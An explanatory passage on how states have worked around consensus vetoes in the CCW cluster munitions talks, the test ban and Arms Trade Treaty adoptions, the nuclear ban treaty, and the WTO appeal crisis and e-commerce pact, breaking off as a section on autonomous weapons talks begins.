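The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) contains the case for accepting the protocol. India said the protocol would have affected states that make and stockpile more than 85% of the world's cluster munitions. France, a party to the 2008 convention, estimated that the protocol's effect on stocks would be four to five times that of the convention alone. Ukraine said it would have had to give up more than 60% of its 700,000 tons. Israel argued that states outside the convention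 would otherwise face no specific restrictions.

Opponents replied that armies were unlikely to use munitions more than 30 years old anyway. By giving them up, producers would get what an Austrian official called a "seal of approval for continued use" of newer ones. The Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* quotes the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that the draft went back on standards already set. Had the protocol been adopted, a government under pressure to join the convention could have pointed to it instead.

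France disputed this, arguing that a limit on gas emissions does not legitimise pollution up to that limit. The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because a factory that stays within the limit can still say it obeys the law, and an army using newer cluster munitions could have said the same.

Some opponents were open to a protocol in principle. Ireland was ready to negotiate one "compatible with and complementary to" the convention, according to a government statement published by the Oireachtas (2012), Ireland's parliament. Austria, Mexico and Norway had offered an alternative draft that avoided defining cluster munitions, but the conference never seriously debated it.

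On the last afternoon, 25 November, the United States proposed removing several references to the weapons' use so that the draft would not seem to authorise it. After a 50-minute break, Costa Rica read a statement for 50 states saying there was no consensus. The conference president still asked whether any party opposed adoption. Honduras replied that it was surprised by the question, and Norway, Uruguay, Austria and Ecuador restated their support for Costa Rica. The president then dropped the protocol.

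One objection would have been enough, but objecting as a group of 50 made it harder to blame or pressure a single government. Nigeria's delegate said the president's question could be taken as a challenge to stand up against the United States. Israel complained that some of the 50 were not CCW members and that others had never attended the expert talks. Poland called the 50 obstructive and noted that they were not a majority. In 2006 Israel had itself opposed a CCW mandate on cluster munitions, and a minority had been enough to block it.

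The pro-ban states did not use the CCW's consensus rule in 2006, when they had no treaty to protect. By 2011 they had a convention banning cluster munitions, and the CCW was about to adopt a weaker standard. They had negotiated the convention outside the CCW but kept their seats there, so any of them could block the weaker standard. They could not force the United States to accept the convention, but they could deny the United States a CCW protocol that allowed what the convention banned.

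But the convention's supporters were divided. Australia and Germany were willing to work with the draft, and Denmark joined Costa Rica's statement but said the failure was in no one's interests. Britain, which had earlier shown some support for a protocol, stayed silent in the official sessions, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*.

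The refusal did harm if the protocol would really have led to the destruction of weapons. France's delegate called the refusal a gamble that the convention alone could restrain countries outside it. The United States said it would keep following its own policy, which was to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1% after 2018, but the Pentagon abandoned that deadline in 2017. The protocol might not have prevented this, since its 12-year deferral would have run until at least 2023 even if the United States had ratified it immediately.

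## How did the General Assembly adopt an Arms Trade Treaty that three states had blocked?

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common rules for deciding when a state may export conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting it by consensus. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Its supporters could act this quickly because they had planned for a blocked conference. They also had a precedent from 1996, when the Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in much the same way.

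### The test ban of 1996

In December 1995 the Assembly agreed by consensus that states should conclude a test-ban treaty the following year. When the Conference on Disarmament resumed negotiations in January, the draft still contained about 1,200 disputed passages, by the Acronym Institute's count. By August negotiators had a text that almost everyone could accept, but India refused it.

*History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives India's two main reasons. The nuclear powers had not committed to eliminating their own weapons by a set date. India also objected to the requirement that 44 named states ratify, calling it unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

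India blocked the text and also would not agree to forward the negotiating committee's report, as a delegate complained in the General Assembly debate (UN General Assembly, 1996), so the Conference had nothing it could officially send to New York. Richard Butler, Australia's ambassador, argued that one state had gone beyond its "absolute right to agree or disagree with the text" (United Nations, 1996).

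Australia got round this by submitting the text on its own. The December resolution had allowed the Assembly to reopen the subject, and on 22 August Australia asked it to do so and attached a treaty identical to the Geneva draft. Butler called the move "merely procedural", Inter Press Service reported. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

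After the vote, a reporter asked Butler whether India's objections left the treaty "dead in the water" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Australia*, 1996). Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (Persico, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, 2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44 listed states, which had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. Of those 44, 35 have ratified, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

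The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant, it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

The list made sense because a test ban does little if it leaves out the states able to test, and a nuclear power may not want to give up testing while a rival can continue. But each state on the list can wait for the others to ratify first. Australia could not have dropped the clause without reopening a text that the nuclear powers had accepted, so the Assembly adopted the treaty with the clause in it, and India kept its veto over entry into force.

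Adoption still achieved something, since 188 states have signed the treaty. The organisation set up to prepare for it has brought into service more than 90% of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. Fewer than a dozen nuclear tests have taken place in the past three decades, although the treaty is only partly responsible.

### The American condition

The five permanent members of the Security Council tried to agree on guidelines for arms exports in 1991, but their talks had collapsed by the end of 1992. Campaigners took up the idea of a treaty. When they launched a worldwide campaign in 2003, only Cambodia, Costa Rica and Mali publicly supported them, according to Mack and Wood's *Civil society and the drive towards an Arms Trade Treaty*.

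Britain wanted a treaty too, but could not interest the other major powers. *The UK's role in the UN Arms Trade Treaty*, an article in the British government magazine Civil Service Quarterly, describes how British diplomats turned instead to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. They recruited Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya, each of which could win over its neighbours. In December 2006 the Assembly voted 153 to 1, with 24 abstentions, for the seven governments' resolution to start work on a treaty.

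The United States cast the only vote against, and did so again on the next resolution in 2008. An American ambassador argued that year that the major exporters would join only a weak treaty, and that such a treaty would legitimise poor standards (Fellmeth, 2012, *The U.N. Arms Trade Treaty*).

The United States could not stop the process by voting against it, but a treaty that left the country out would have missed most of the arms trade. By Mack and Wood's figures, the United States made almost 70% of the world's conventional arms sales in 2008. In October 2009 the Obama administration offered to support negotiations if the treaty conference worked by consensus. Other governments and campaigners protested that this would give every country a veto, as in the Conference on Disarmament. The sponsors accepted the condition anyway, and only Zimbabwe voted against the resolution that called the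 conference.

The Assembly could have negotiated the treaty under its own voting rules. Its members instead required consensus to bring in the largest exporter, and that rule also gave Iran, North Korea and Syria a veto.

The conference met in New York in July 2012 and lost almost two days to a dispute over the status of Palestine and the Holy See. Its president, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, did not present a complete draft until 26 July, the day before the end. Fellmeth attributes the conference's failure mainly to late objections from the United States and Russia, with Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela also opposed. Fifty-one senators had written to the US president claiming that the treaty could threaten Americans' right to own guns, a letter that *The Economist* traced to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. The United States had demanded the consensus rule and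 was the first state to benefit from it. It said that it had no "core" objections and would support another conference.

### A way back to the Assembly

In December 2012 the Assembly voted 133 to none, with 17 abstentions, to hold a final conference the following March, according to the United Nations. It kept the consensus rule and made the July draft the basis for negotiation. But the text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *The arms trade treaty* (2013), has a new seventh paragraph in which the Assembly decided to "remain seized of the matter" during its current session, meaning it kept the subject on its agenda. It also called on the conference president to report on the outcome as soon as possible after 28 March.

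Neither half of the paragraph mentions a vote, but campaigners had lobbied hard for the paragraph. Oxfam explained at the time, in *UN Diplomats agree to conclude Arms Trade Treaty negotiations in 2013*, that it would allow supporters to send a blocked text to the Assembly. Peter Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who presided over the second conference, later called the paragraph an "off-ramp" and, in *Arms Trade Treaty*, credited it with letting delegations take the text to the Assembly legitimately.

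The paragraph also prevented a repeat of 1996, when India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from forwarding even a report on the test ban treaty, and Australia had to submit the text as its own paper. In 2013 the president had instructions to report to the General Assembly whatever happened, and the subject was already on the Assembly's agenda. A state that blocked consensus could delay the treaty by a few days and prevent its adoption by consensus, but could no longer keep it from the Assembly. Supporters did not need to leave the UN and repeat the Ottawa process, though they could have.

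Woolcott maintains that consensus remained the goal throughout, although delegations might have tried less hard to reach it because the majority knew it could win a vote. He appointed 11 facilitators to lead informal talks on the difficult articles and issued three drafts, each of which he considers stronger than the last. Singapore, which voted for the treaty, complained that some articles had appeared late, with little time for debate.

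### The last day of the conference

The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* reports that at the final meeting on 28 March, Iran's delegate raised a point of order before Woolcott could put the text to the conference. He objected that the treaty did not forbid arming aggressors, protected gun ownership to suit one country's constitution, and left importers dependent on exporters' judgement. North Korea's delegate objected that exporters could abuse the rules on human rights and UN arms embargoes. Syria's delegate wanted a ban on supplying armed groups, at a time when foreign governments were arming the rebels fighting his government.

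Some of these complaints were self-serving, and France's delegate said that states under sanctions were once again blocking everyone else. But many governments shared the complaints. The Arab Group wanted a reference to peoples under foreign occupation, and India, Nicaragua and Russia criticised the treaty for not banning transfers to non-state groups.

Woolcott suspended the meeting. When it resumed, the three states objected again, and Syria's delegate read out a UN legal opinion that consensus means adoption without formal objections. Mexico then proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no definition of consensus. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Japan and Nigeria agreed, but Russia's delegate called the proposal an unacceptable manipulation.

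Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. Mexico's reading would have made the consensus rule meaningless and left the treaty's legality open to challenge. The Assembly was due to meet within days, so there was little reason to take that risk. Kenya then announced, for itself and 11 other states, that they would ask the Assembly to adopt the text. The United States, which had insisted on consensus in 2009, was one of the 11.

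### The vote and the abstentions

Costa Rica introduced the resolution on 2 April with the support of 64 other states, and 44 more added their names. British ministers and senior officials had phoned their counterparts around the world to win votes. The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade* records 154 votes in favour, 3 against, 23 abstentions and 13 absences.

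The abstaining states included China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Several abstaining states, including Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia, said the treaty favoured exporters over importers. India feared that exporters would use it as a political tool. Russia thought the omission of non-state groups was a serious flaw. China and Egypt also objected to adopting the treaty by vote, and Egypt's delegate called doing so for a disarmament agreement "a dangerous precedent". Pakistan voted in favour but insisted that the vote did not change the meaning of consensus.

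China had told the conference that it would support adoption by consensus, and Russia had been ready not to object. If Iran, North Korea and Syria had stayed silent, the treaty would have passed with the apparent assent of both. In the General Assembly vote, China and Russia had to take a public position, and both abstained. The three blocking states could not prevent the treaty's adoption, but they did prevent its supporters from claiming that these two major arms exporters had accepted it.

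### What the consensus condition did to the text

The treaty applies to small arms and to seven categories of larger weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles. Article 6 forbids a state to transfer weapons if doing so would break a UN arms embargo, or if it knows they would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the weapons could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The government must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains after it has considered ways to reduce the danger. Governments must also keep records and report on their exports.

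Ray Acheson and Beatrice Fihn, of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, argued in *The failure of consensus* (2013) that the consensus rule had led supporters to concede too much. They complained of a narrow scope, incomplete rules on ammunition and parts, and no real gain in transparency. The treatment of ammunition supports their case. According to Fellmeth, most governments wanted to include it in the treaty's scope, but China, India and the United States did not. The final text covers ammunition in a separate article, which applies the export tests to it but leaves it out of several other obligations, such as those on preventing diversion.

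It is harder to show that consensus alone caused these weaknesses. Supporters would have wanted American participation under any rule, and a government that can refuse to join has bargaining power even without a veto, as Britain and Germany showed in the cluster munitions talks. Acheson and Fihn opposed the consensus rule before the talks failed, while Woolcott, who defends the result, was the treaty's chief negotiator. He argues that working within the UN gave the treaty the widest possible support. The three states that used their veto got almost nothing for it in the text, and most of the visible concessions went to exporters.

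Supporters then put the compromise text to the Assembly unchanged. Because they now needed only a majority, they could in principle have restored what they had given up, but that would have lost them the support of the United States and probably others. The treaty therefore kept the concessions made to reach consensus, even though consensus had failed. Starting six years after the treaty entered into force, its members can amend it by a three-quarters majority if they cannot agree unanimously.

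### A nuclear weapon ban under voting rules

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons went further in 2017 and avoided the consensus rule from the start. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference to negotiate a ban under the Assembly's own rules of procedure, which allow voting. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Britain and France publicly opposed the talks, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend.

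The conference finished within four months of opening. On 7 July it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The treaty bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for the existing nuclear powers. Those powers could not have accepted such a text in the Conference on Disarmament, and because they were absent, no state at the negotiations would have to dismantle a warhead under it. The arms trade negotiators had accepted a weaker text to keep the largest exporter involved, but supporters of the nuclear ban judged that no text they wanted would bring in the states with the weapons.

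### Entry rules and the limits of a vote

Each of the three treaties got past states that opposed it, but they set very different conditions for taking effect.

| Treaty | How states adopted it | Ratifications needed for entry into force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Assembly vote, 158 to 3 | 44 named states | Not in force; 35 of the 44 have ratified |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Assembly vote, 154 to 3 | Any 50 states | In force since 24 December 2014 |
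| Nuclear weapon ban, 2017 | Vote at a conference called by the Assembly, 122 to 1 | Any 50 states | In force since 22 January 2021 |

The arms trade negotiators first considered requiring 65 ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, then settled on 50. Cuba complained that the final text did not require the main exporters to ratify. That requirement would have made sense for a treaty about exports, but it would have repeated the test ban's mistake, because Russia and China abstained in the vote and either could have kept the treaty out of force by not ratifying.

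The General Assembly can adopt a text by vote over the objections of a few states and open it for signature as a UN treaty. Abstentions do not count against the text, so governments with doubts can let it pass without endorsing it. This works only when a large majority already wants the treaty and the text is nearly finished. The vote cannot oblige any state to join, and it does not relax strict requirements for entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty received 158 votes in the Assembly but is not in force because nine required ratifications are missing.

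## How do WTO members hear appeals when the appeal court has no judges?

The states that moved the mine, cluster munition and arms trade talks elsewhere wanted new rules. WTO members already had trade rules they accepted, but after December 2019 the WTO had too few judges to hear appeals. Some members responded by setting up the MPIA, an arrangement for hearing appeals that needs the consent of only the two governments in a dispute. Another group tried something similar for digital trade in 2026 and met far more resistance.

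### How a dispute runs

A government that believes another member has broken WTO rules must first ask that member for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel, according to a University of Oslo glossary of dispute terms. A panel is normally three trade specialists who act as a court of first instance. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat.

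In WTO disputes, the consensus rule works in reverse. The government facing the complaint can refuse a panel once, but at the next meeting the Dispute Settlement Body sets one up unless every member, including the complainant, agrees not to. This rule, called negative consensus, also applies when the body adopts a panel's report, which makes the ruling binding, and when it authorises the winner to retaliate against a loser that does not comply. Retaliation usually means higher tariffs on the loser's goods, in proportion to the harm done. Before the WTO replaced the old trade agreement in 1995, a losing government could veto the ruling against it. The WTO's founders removed that veto and let the loser appeal instead.

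The Appellate Body has seven seats. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each case, deciding only questions of law. In 2016 governments appealed 88% of panel reports, compared with an average of 68% over the previous ten years.

The drafters applied negative consensus to panels, reports and retaliation but left appointments under ordinary consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. *Blueprint for a Plurilateral WTO Arbitration Agreement Under Article 25* calls this an "apparent design flaw". Negative consensus would have worked poorly for appointments, since any one member could have forced through its own candidate, but the drafters could have provided for a vote if consensus failed.

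### How the Appellate Body ran out of members

American complaints about the Appellate Body began well before Donald Trump's presidency. Lester's *Would the United States Join the MPIA?* lists several. The United States said that the Appellate Body gave advisory opinions on points it did not need to decide, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent, and overran its 90-day limit without asking the parties. It also objected to members hearing cases after their terms had ended. Rulings that the United States had lost, especially on how it calculated anti-dumping duties, lay behind these procedural complaints.

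In 2016 the Obama administration refused Seung Wha Chang of South Korea a second term on the Appellate Body because it disapproved of rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked the WTO from starting to select any members. The Appellate Body shrank as terms ran out, to four members at the end of 2017 and three after September 2018. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only Hong Zhao of China, one member of the three needed to hear a case. Her term ended in November 2020.

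The complaint about delay was fair because the Appellate Body often missed its deadline. The complaint about precedent is harder to judge. Following past rulings closely makes a court's decisions more predictable, but it can also let the court gradually make law that no government has agreed to. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States said it had identified 56 examples of such overreach between 2000 and 2019, the WTO reported. The United States also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should work normally while members discuss reform.

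Those discussions have not restored the dispute system, and members missed their own 2024 deadline for doing so. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE: WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), no part of the talks on dispute settlement had moved since December 2024. Members' positions had come closer only on developing countries' access to the system.

### An appeal into the void

Under Article 16.4 of the dispute settlement rules, once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider a panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete. An appeal to a body without judges is never complete. A complainant that won before the panel is left with a report that has no legal force. The loser has no deadline for changing its policy, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The loser can block the report by filing a notice of appeal, even without a good legal argument.

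Clifford Chance's *The WTO's Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (2020) dates the first such appeal to December 2019, when the United States appealed a panel report in a dispute with India. In November 2022, a panel ruled for the EU in its complaint against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. Indonesia appealed in the same way the next month and kept its ban.

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, nevertheless calls it a myth that the system has stopped working. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), she points out that members still use committees, talks and panels. The newspaper reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began. That is about eight a year, down from about 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years, when members brought almost 600 disputes.

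Many disputes still end without an appeal. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves, according to a WTO release in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Governments can also delay, as China and Türkiye have done by repeatedly asking the Dispute Settlement Body to postpone a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars, most recently until 17 December 2026. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes how the parties to a dispute over cigarettes in Thailand used a facilitator to help them settle. Settlement was always one aim of the system, but a complainant may have to accept less if it knows its opponent can block a ruling by appealing to a court with no judges.

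### How the interim arrangement works

The EU circulated a draft of a substitute for the Appellate Body in May 2019, before the body stopped work. In March 2020, ministers from the EU and 15 other members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Iceland, Pakistan and Ukraine had joined by the end of April, when the group notified the arrangement to the WTO.

The MPIA is based on Article 25 of the dispute settlement rules, which describes arbitration as an "alternative means of dispute settlement" for clearly defined issues. Members had hardly ever used it until the MPIA's founders turned it into an appeal stage after an ordinary panel. In the MPIA text, published by the WTO, participants only "indicate their intention" to use arbitration in this way. The two governments in each dispute make a binding promise when they sign an arbitration agreement, which they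 are meant to do within 60 days of the panel's creation, before either knows who will win.

An appeal then goes through these steps:

1. The panel gives its final report to the two parties but does not yet circulate it to other members.
2. A party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work, at least ten days before the report is due to circulate.
3. It files a notice of appeal within 20 days of the suspension.
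4. The WTO draws three arbitrators at random from a standing pool of ten, whom the participating members have chosen.
5. The arbitrators rule within 90 days, unless both parties agree to an extension. They may address only the issues that the parties have raised and that they must decide to resolve the dispute.
6. They notify the award to the Dispute Settlement Body, which does not vote on it.

The panel is suspended before its report is circulated because circulation would start the 60-day period in which the Dispute Settlement Body must adopt the report unless a party appeals. The only appeal court named in the rules has no judges. If the suspension lasts more than 12 months, the panel's authority lapses. The award then replaces the report and includes any of the panel's findings that nobody appealed.

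An arbitration award under Article 25 does not need to be adopted, because the parties agree in advance to abide by it. A panel report, by contrast, binds the parties only once the Dispute Settlement Body has adopted it. The ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation also apply to Article 25 awards. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to retaliate, and under negative consensus the loser cannot block the request. The participants thus avoided the appointment of judges, the only decision that needed ordinary consensus, and kept the rest of the system.

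The founders also dealt with some American complaints. Regulating for Globalization's *Born out of Necessity* (2020) presents the firm time limit and the ban on unnecessary opinions as reforms that respond to the Appellate Body's critics. The founders tried to satisfy both sides on precedent. The preamble reaffirms the value of "consistency and predictability" in interpreting the rules, but bars awards from adding to or reducing members' rights and obligations. The United States was not won over, and in June 2020 its ambassador in Geneva complained to the director-general that the arrangement repeated the Appellate Body's faults and would draw on WTO money and staff.

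### Frozen fries and patent injunctions

The participants had completed two appeals by March 2026. The first was about anti-dumping duties that Colombia imposed in November 2018 on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Anti-dumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that a government believes exporters are selling abroad too cheaply. The EU complained a year later, and the Dispute Settlement Body set up a panel in June 2020. In July the two sides notified the WTO that they had agreed to use arbitration for any appeal.

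The panel ruled mostly against Colombia, which had the panel suspend its work and filed a notice of appeal on 6 October 2022. If Colombia had stayed out of the MPIA, it could have appealed to the empty Appellate Body and kept its import duties without further legal risk. Instead, three arbitrators issued their award on 21 December, 76 days after the notice. They upheld most of the panel's findings but overturned one about the evidence Colombia needed before opening its investigation. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, lists the innovations in that first procedure and expects more to follow. He was one of the three arbitrators, so he knows the procedure well but is not a neutral judge of it.

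The dispute continued after the award. Colombia recalculated its duties instead of dropping them, and in 2024 the EU returned to the WTO to argue that Colombia had still not complied. Disputes over compliance also happen after ordinary WTO rulings. The arrangement gave the EU a binding award and the means to enforce it, which is as much as the Appellate Body could have given.

In the second case the EU complained about anti-suit injunctions, which Chinese courts had issued from 2020. These orders forbade owners of telecoms patents to enforce them in foreign courts, with fines of up to one million yuan a day for disobeying. The EU argued that China was using the orders to push down the price of European companies' technology. The panel rejected most of the EU's case, and the EU appealed in April 2025.

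On 21 July 2025, 90 days after the notice of appeal, the arbitrators overturned the panel on the main point. They held that a WTO member may not undermine the patent rights that other members must protect in their own territories, and that China's policy did so. China, which had promised to accept arbitration before the panel ruled, had 90 days to comply. Without the arrangement, the EU could have accepted a panel report that went mostly against it or appealed to a court with no judges, and neither would have produced a ruling against China.

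The arrangement has heard only two appeals in six years. Okonjo-Iweala argues that its "real success" is its members' commitment not to appeal into the void against each other. This is plausible, because a government that cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle or comply. But some of those governments would have complied anyway, and nobody can count the appeals into the void that the arrangement prevented.

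### Whom it leaves out

The MPIA had 52 members in 2022, according to VanLuchene (2022). It grew to 62, covering 60.4% of world trade, when Cambodia joined in September 2026, The Brussels Times reported from a European Commission release. Members include the EU and each of its 27 member states, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Australia. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye are not members.

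Members' share of world trade overstates the arrangement's reach, because the arrangement applies only when both parties to a dispute have joined. If members traded with everyone in proportion to size, only about 36% of world trade would be between two members. In November 2026 Brazil, a founding member, asked for a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States refused, which it can do only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the court that has no judges. China faces the same risk in its case against Indian tariffs and solar subsidies, for which the Dispute Settlement Body set up a panel in June 2026.

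Governments outside the MPIA can still use Article 25 for a single dispute. Türkiye did so in a case about medicines, and its appeal against the EU led to an award in July 2022, five months before the award on fries. In June 2026 the EU told members that it had agreed with Indonesia on a procedure for a palm oil dispute, including appeal arbitration if needed, according to EIN Presswire's meeting report *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join the MPIA.

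A government that expects to lose cases may prefer to stay out of the arbitration arrangement, since WTO law does not penalize it for doing so and it can still block rulings by appealing to the court with no judges. Participants can offer only reciprocity as a reason to join. A government that stays out cannot hold them to arbitration either, so they can block rulings in its favor the same way.

### The EU's threat of countermeasures

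The EU tried to discourage governments from staying out of appeal arbitration. Under a 2014 law, it could retaliate in a WTO dispute only after the Dispute Settlement Body had authorised it. Regulation 2021/167, in force since February 2021, lets the EU retaliate without that authorisation if a panel has upheld at least some of its claims and the other government has appealed to the court with no judges and refused appeal arbitration under Article 25. The EU can then raise tariffs, limit imports or restrict access to public contracts, services markets and intellectual property protection, in proportion to the harm.

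The last condition matters most because, under the regulation, a government can avoid countermeasures by agreeing to arbitrate that one dispute, without joining the MPIA. It still faces WTO-authorised retaliation if it loses the arbitration, but if it appeals to the court that has no judges, it faces countermeasures that the EU imposes without WTO authorisation.

The legal objection to EU retaliation is that Article 23 of the dispute settlement rules forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to retaliate without authorisation. The EU's defenders reply that general international law allows proportionate countermeasures against a breach, and that a government which has disabled the WTO procedure should not be able to use it as protection. An independent panel would also have ruled on the case before the EU acted. But the Appellate Body used to reverse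 some panel findings, so the EU could punish a government for something an appeal would have cleared.

In July 2023 the European Commission opened a consultation on using the regulation against Indonesia over nickel. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Such laws suit large economies. A small country that closes its market to the United States mostly hurts its own consumers, so it needs a working appeal system more than the EU does.

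### A digital trade pact inside the WTO's walls

The group behind the electronic commerce agreement had no equivalent of Article 25. It tried to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook through Annex 4 of the founding treaty, which requires consensus, and dissenting members blocked it twice. On 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 members by the organisers' count adopted "interim arrangements" for bringing the agreement into force among themselves. *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026), a joint release with Japan and Singapore, puts these members' share of global trade at about 70%. One more member has since joined.

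The agreement sets common rules for digital trade. Like the landmine and arms trade treaties, it will take effect after a set number of participants, in this case 45, have accepted it. A senior European diplomat quoted in CNA's *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* called the agreement a message to India and others that "we will proceed anyway" if they use consensus to block everything.

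Any group of states may conclude such a treaty. The objections were to the participants' plan to run it with the WTO's help. Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives governments' acceptances and records when the treaty has enough of them. The plan also involved a committee of participants and support from the WTO Secretariat, including in disputes.

India noted in a letter of 9 July that members had twice failed to reach the consensus needed for Annex 4, and asked on what "institutional basis" the arrangements were operating. The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts* quotes the letter. At the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, India warned that the precedent could have far-reaching effects.

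Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports on the WTO debate about the e-commerce agreement on 14 and 15 July. Pakistan objected to using the director-general and the Secretariat without consulting the other members, which it said would prejudge the reform talks. It did not object to the agreement's content. The United States insisted that the agreement was not a WTO agreement, and Brazil also queried its status. Several of the critics normally support agreements among some of the members, so general hostility to such agreements cannot explain their complaints.

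Pakistan is also a founding member of the MPIA, another substitute that part of the membership runs with WTO support. The two positions are compatible because every member had already accepted Article 25 as part of the WTO's rules, so some could use it without the others consenting again. A new agreement can be added to those rules only by consensus, and the e-commerce group was using WTO institutions without that consensus.

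Singapore and China defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala said that acting as depositary complied fully with international law and that nothing in the WTO's rules prevented it, but she urged the participants to settle the question with the other members. Article 76 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports her first point by allowing an international organisation's chief administrative officer to be a treaty's depositary, but it does not settle whether that officer needs the members' permission. On 24 September the group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions. In October the United States told the General Council that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to take on the role while the agreement remained blocked, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

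India's broader case is weaker than its procedural one. Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO's Geneva meeting* reported that its trade minister, Piyush Goyal, defended consensus in March as protecting each member's right not to bind itself to rules it does not accept. But the e-commerce agreement would not bind India. A better argument is that the whole membership pays for the Secretariat, and that if a blocked group can use it anyway, consensus on Annex 4 means little. India also says members want safeguards before they admit any such agreement. It proposed some in September, and Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) said it was unclear whether India's resistance was softening.

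Support for letting willing groups go ahead is less solid than the number of participants suggests. The blocked investment agreement has 131 participants, which have tried 12 times to add it to WTO rules. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) pointed out that 40 of them belong to the African, Caribbean and Pacific group. In October that group submitted a reform paper arguing that the treaty does not prescribe agreements among some members as a fallback when consensus fails.

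On 7 May, after Brazil refused a four-year extension of the lapsed ban on duties, the United States and 18 other members launched a pact not to impose them, according to Reuters' *19 members of the WTO, including US, agree among themselves* (2026). Japan, Singapore and Australia, which lead the e-commerce agreement, also joined the pact. Two overlapping groups have now replaced the WTO-wide ban, and members outside both are free to charge the duties.

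At the end of 2026 the e-commerce agreement was still outside the WTO's rulebook and not yet in force. The General Council's October meeting ended without decisions (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The participants were going ahead with ratification and aimed for the agreement to enter into force by mid-2027 (Omnitrans, 2026, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*). Switzerland, one of the 67 participants, opened a public consultation on the agreement in October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *WTO: New agreement on digital trade*).

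## Why are the autonomous weapons talks still in the body that blocks them?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Many armed drones fall outside this definition because a remote operator still chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI, as A News points out. The CCW's members have discussed these weapons since 2014. Most governments now say they want a treaty, but Russia, the United States and a few others do not, and the consensus rule has let them stop every attempt to start negotiating one. Canada and Norway responded to similar failures by inviting willing states to their own capitals. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have stayed in the CCW, although they have complained about it for years and warned that it is losing credibility.

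### Twelve years in Geneva

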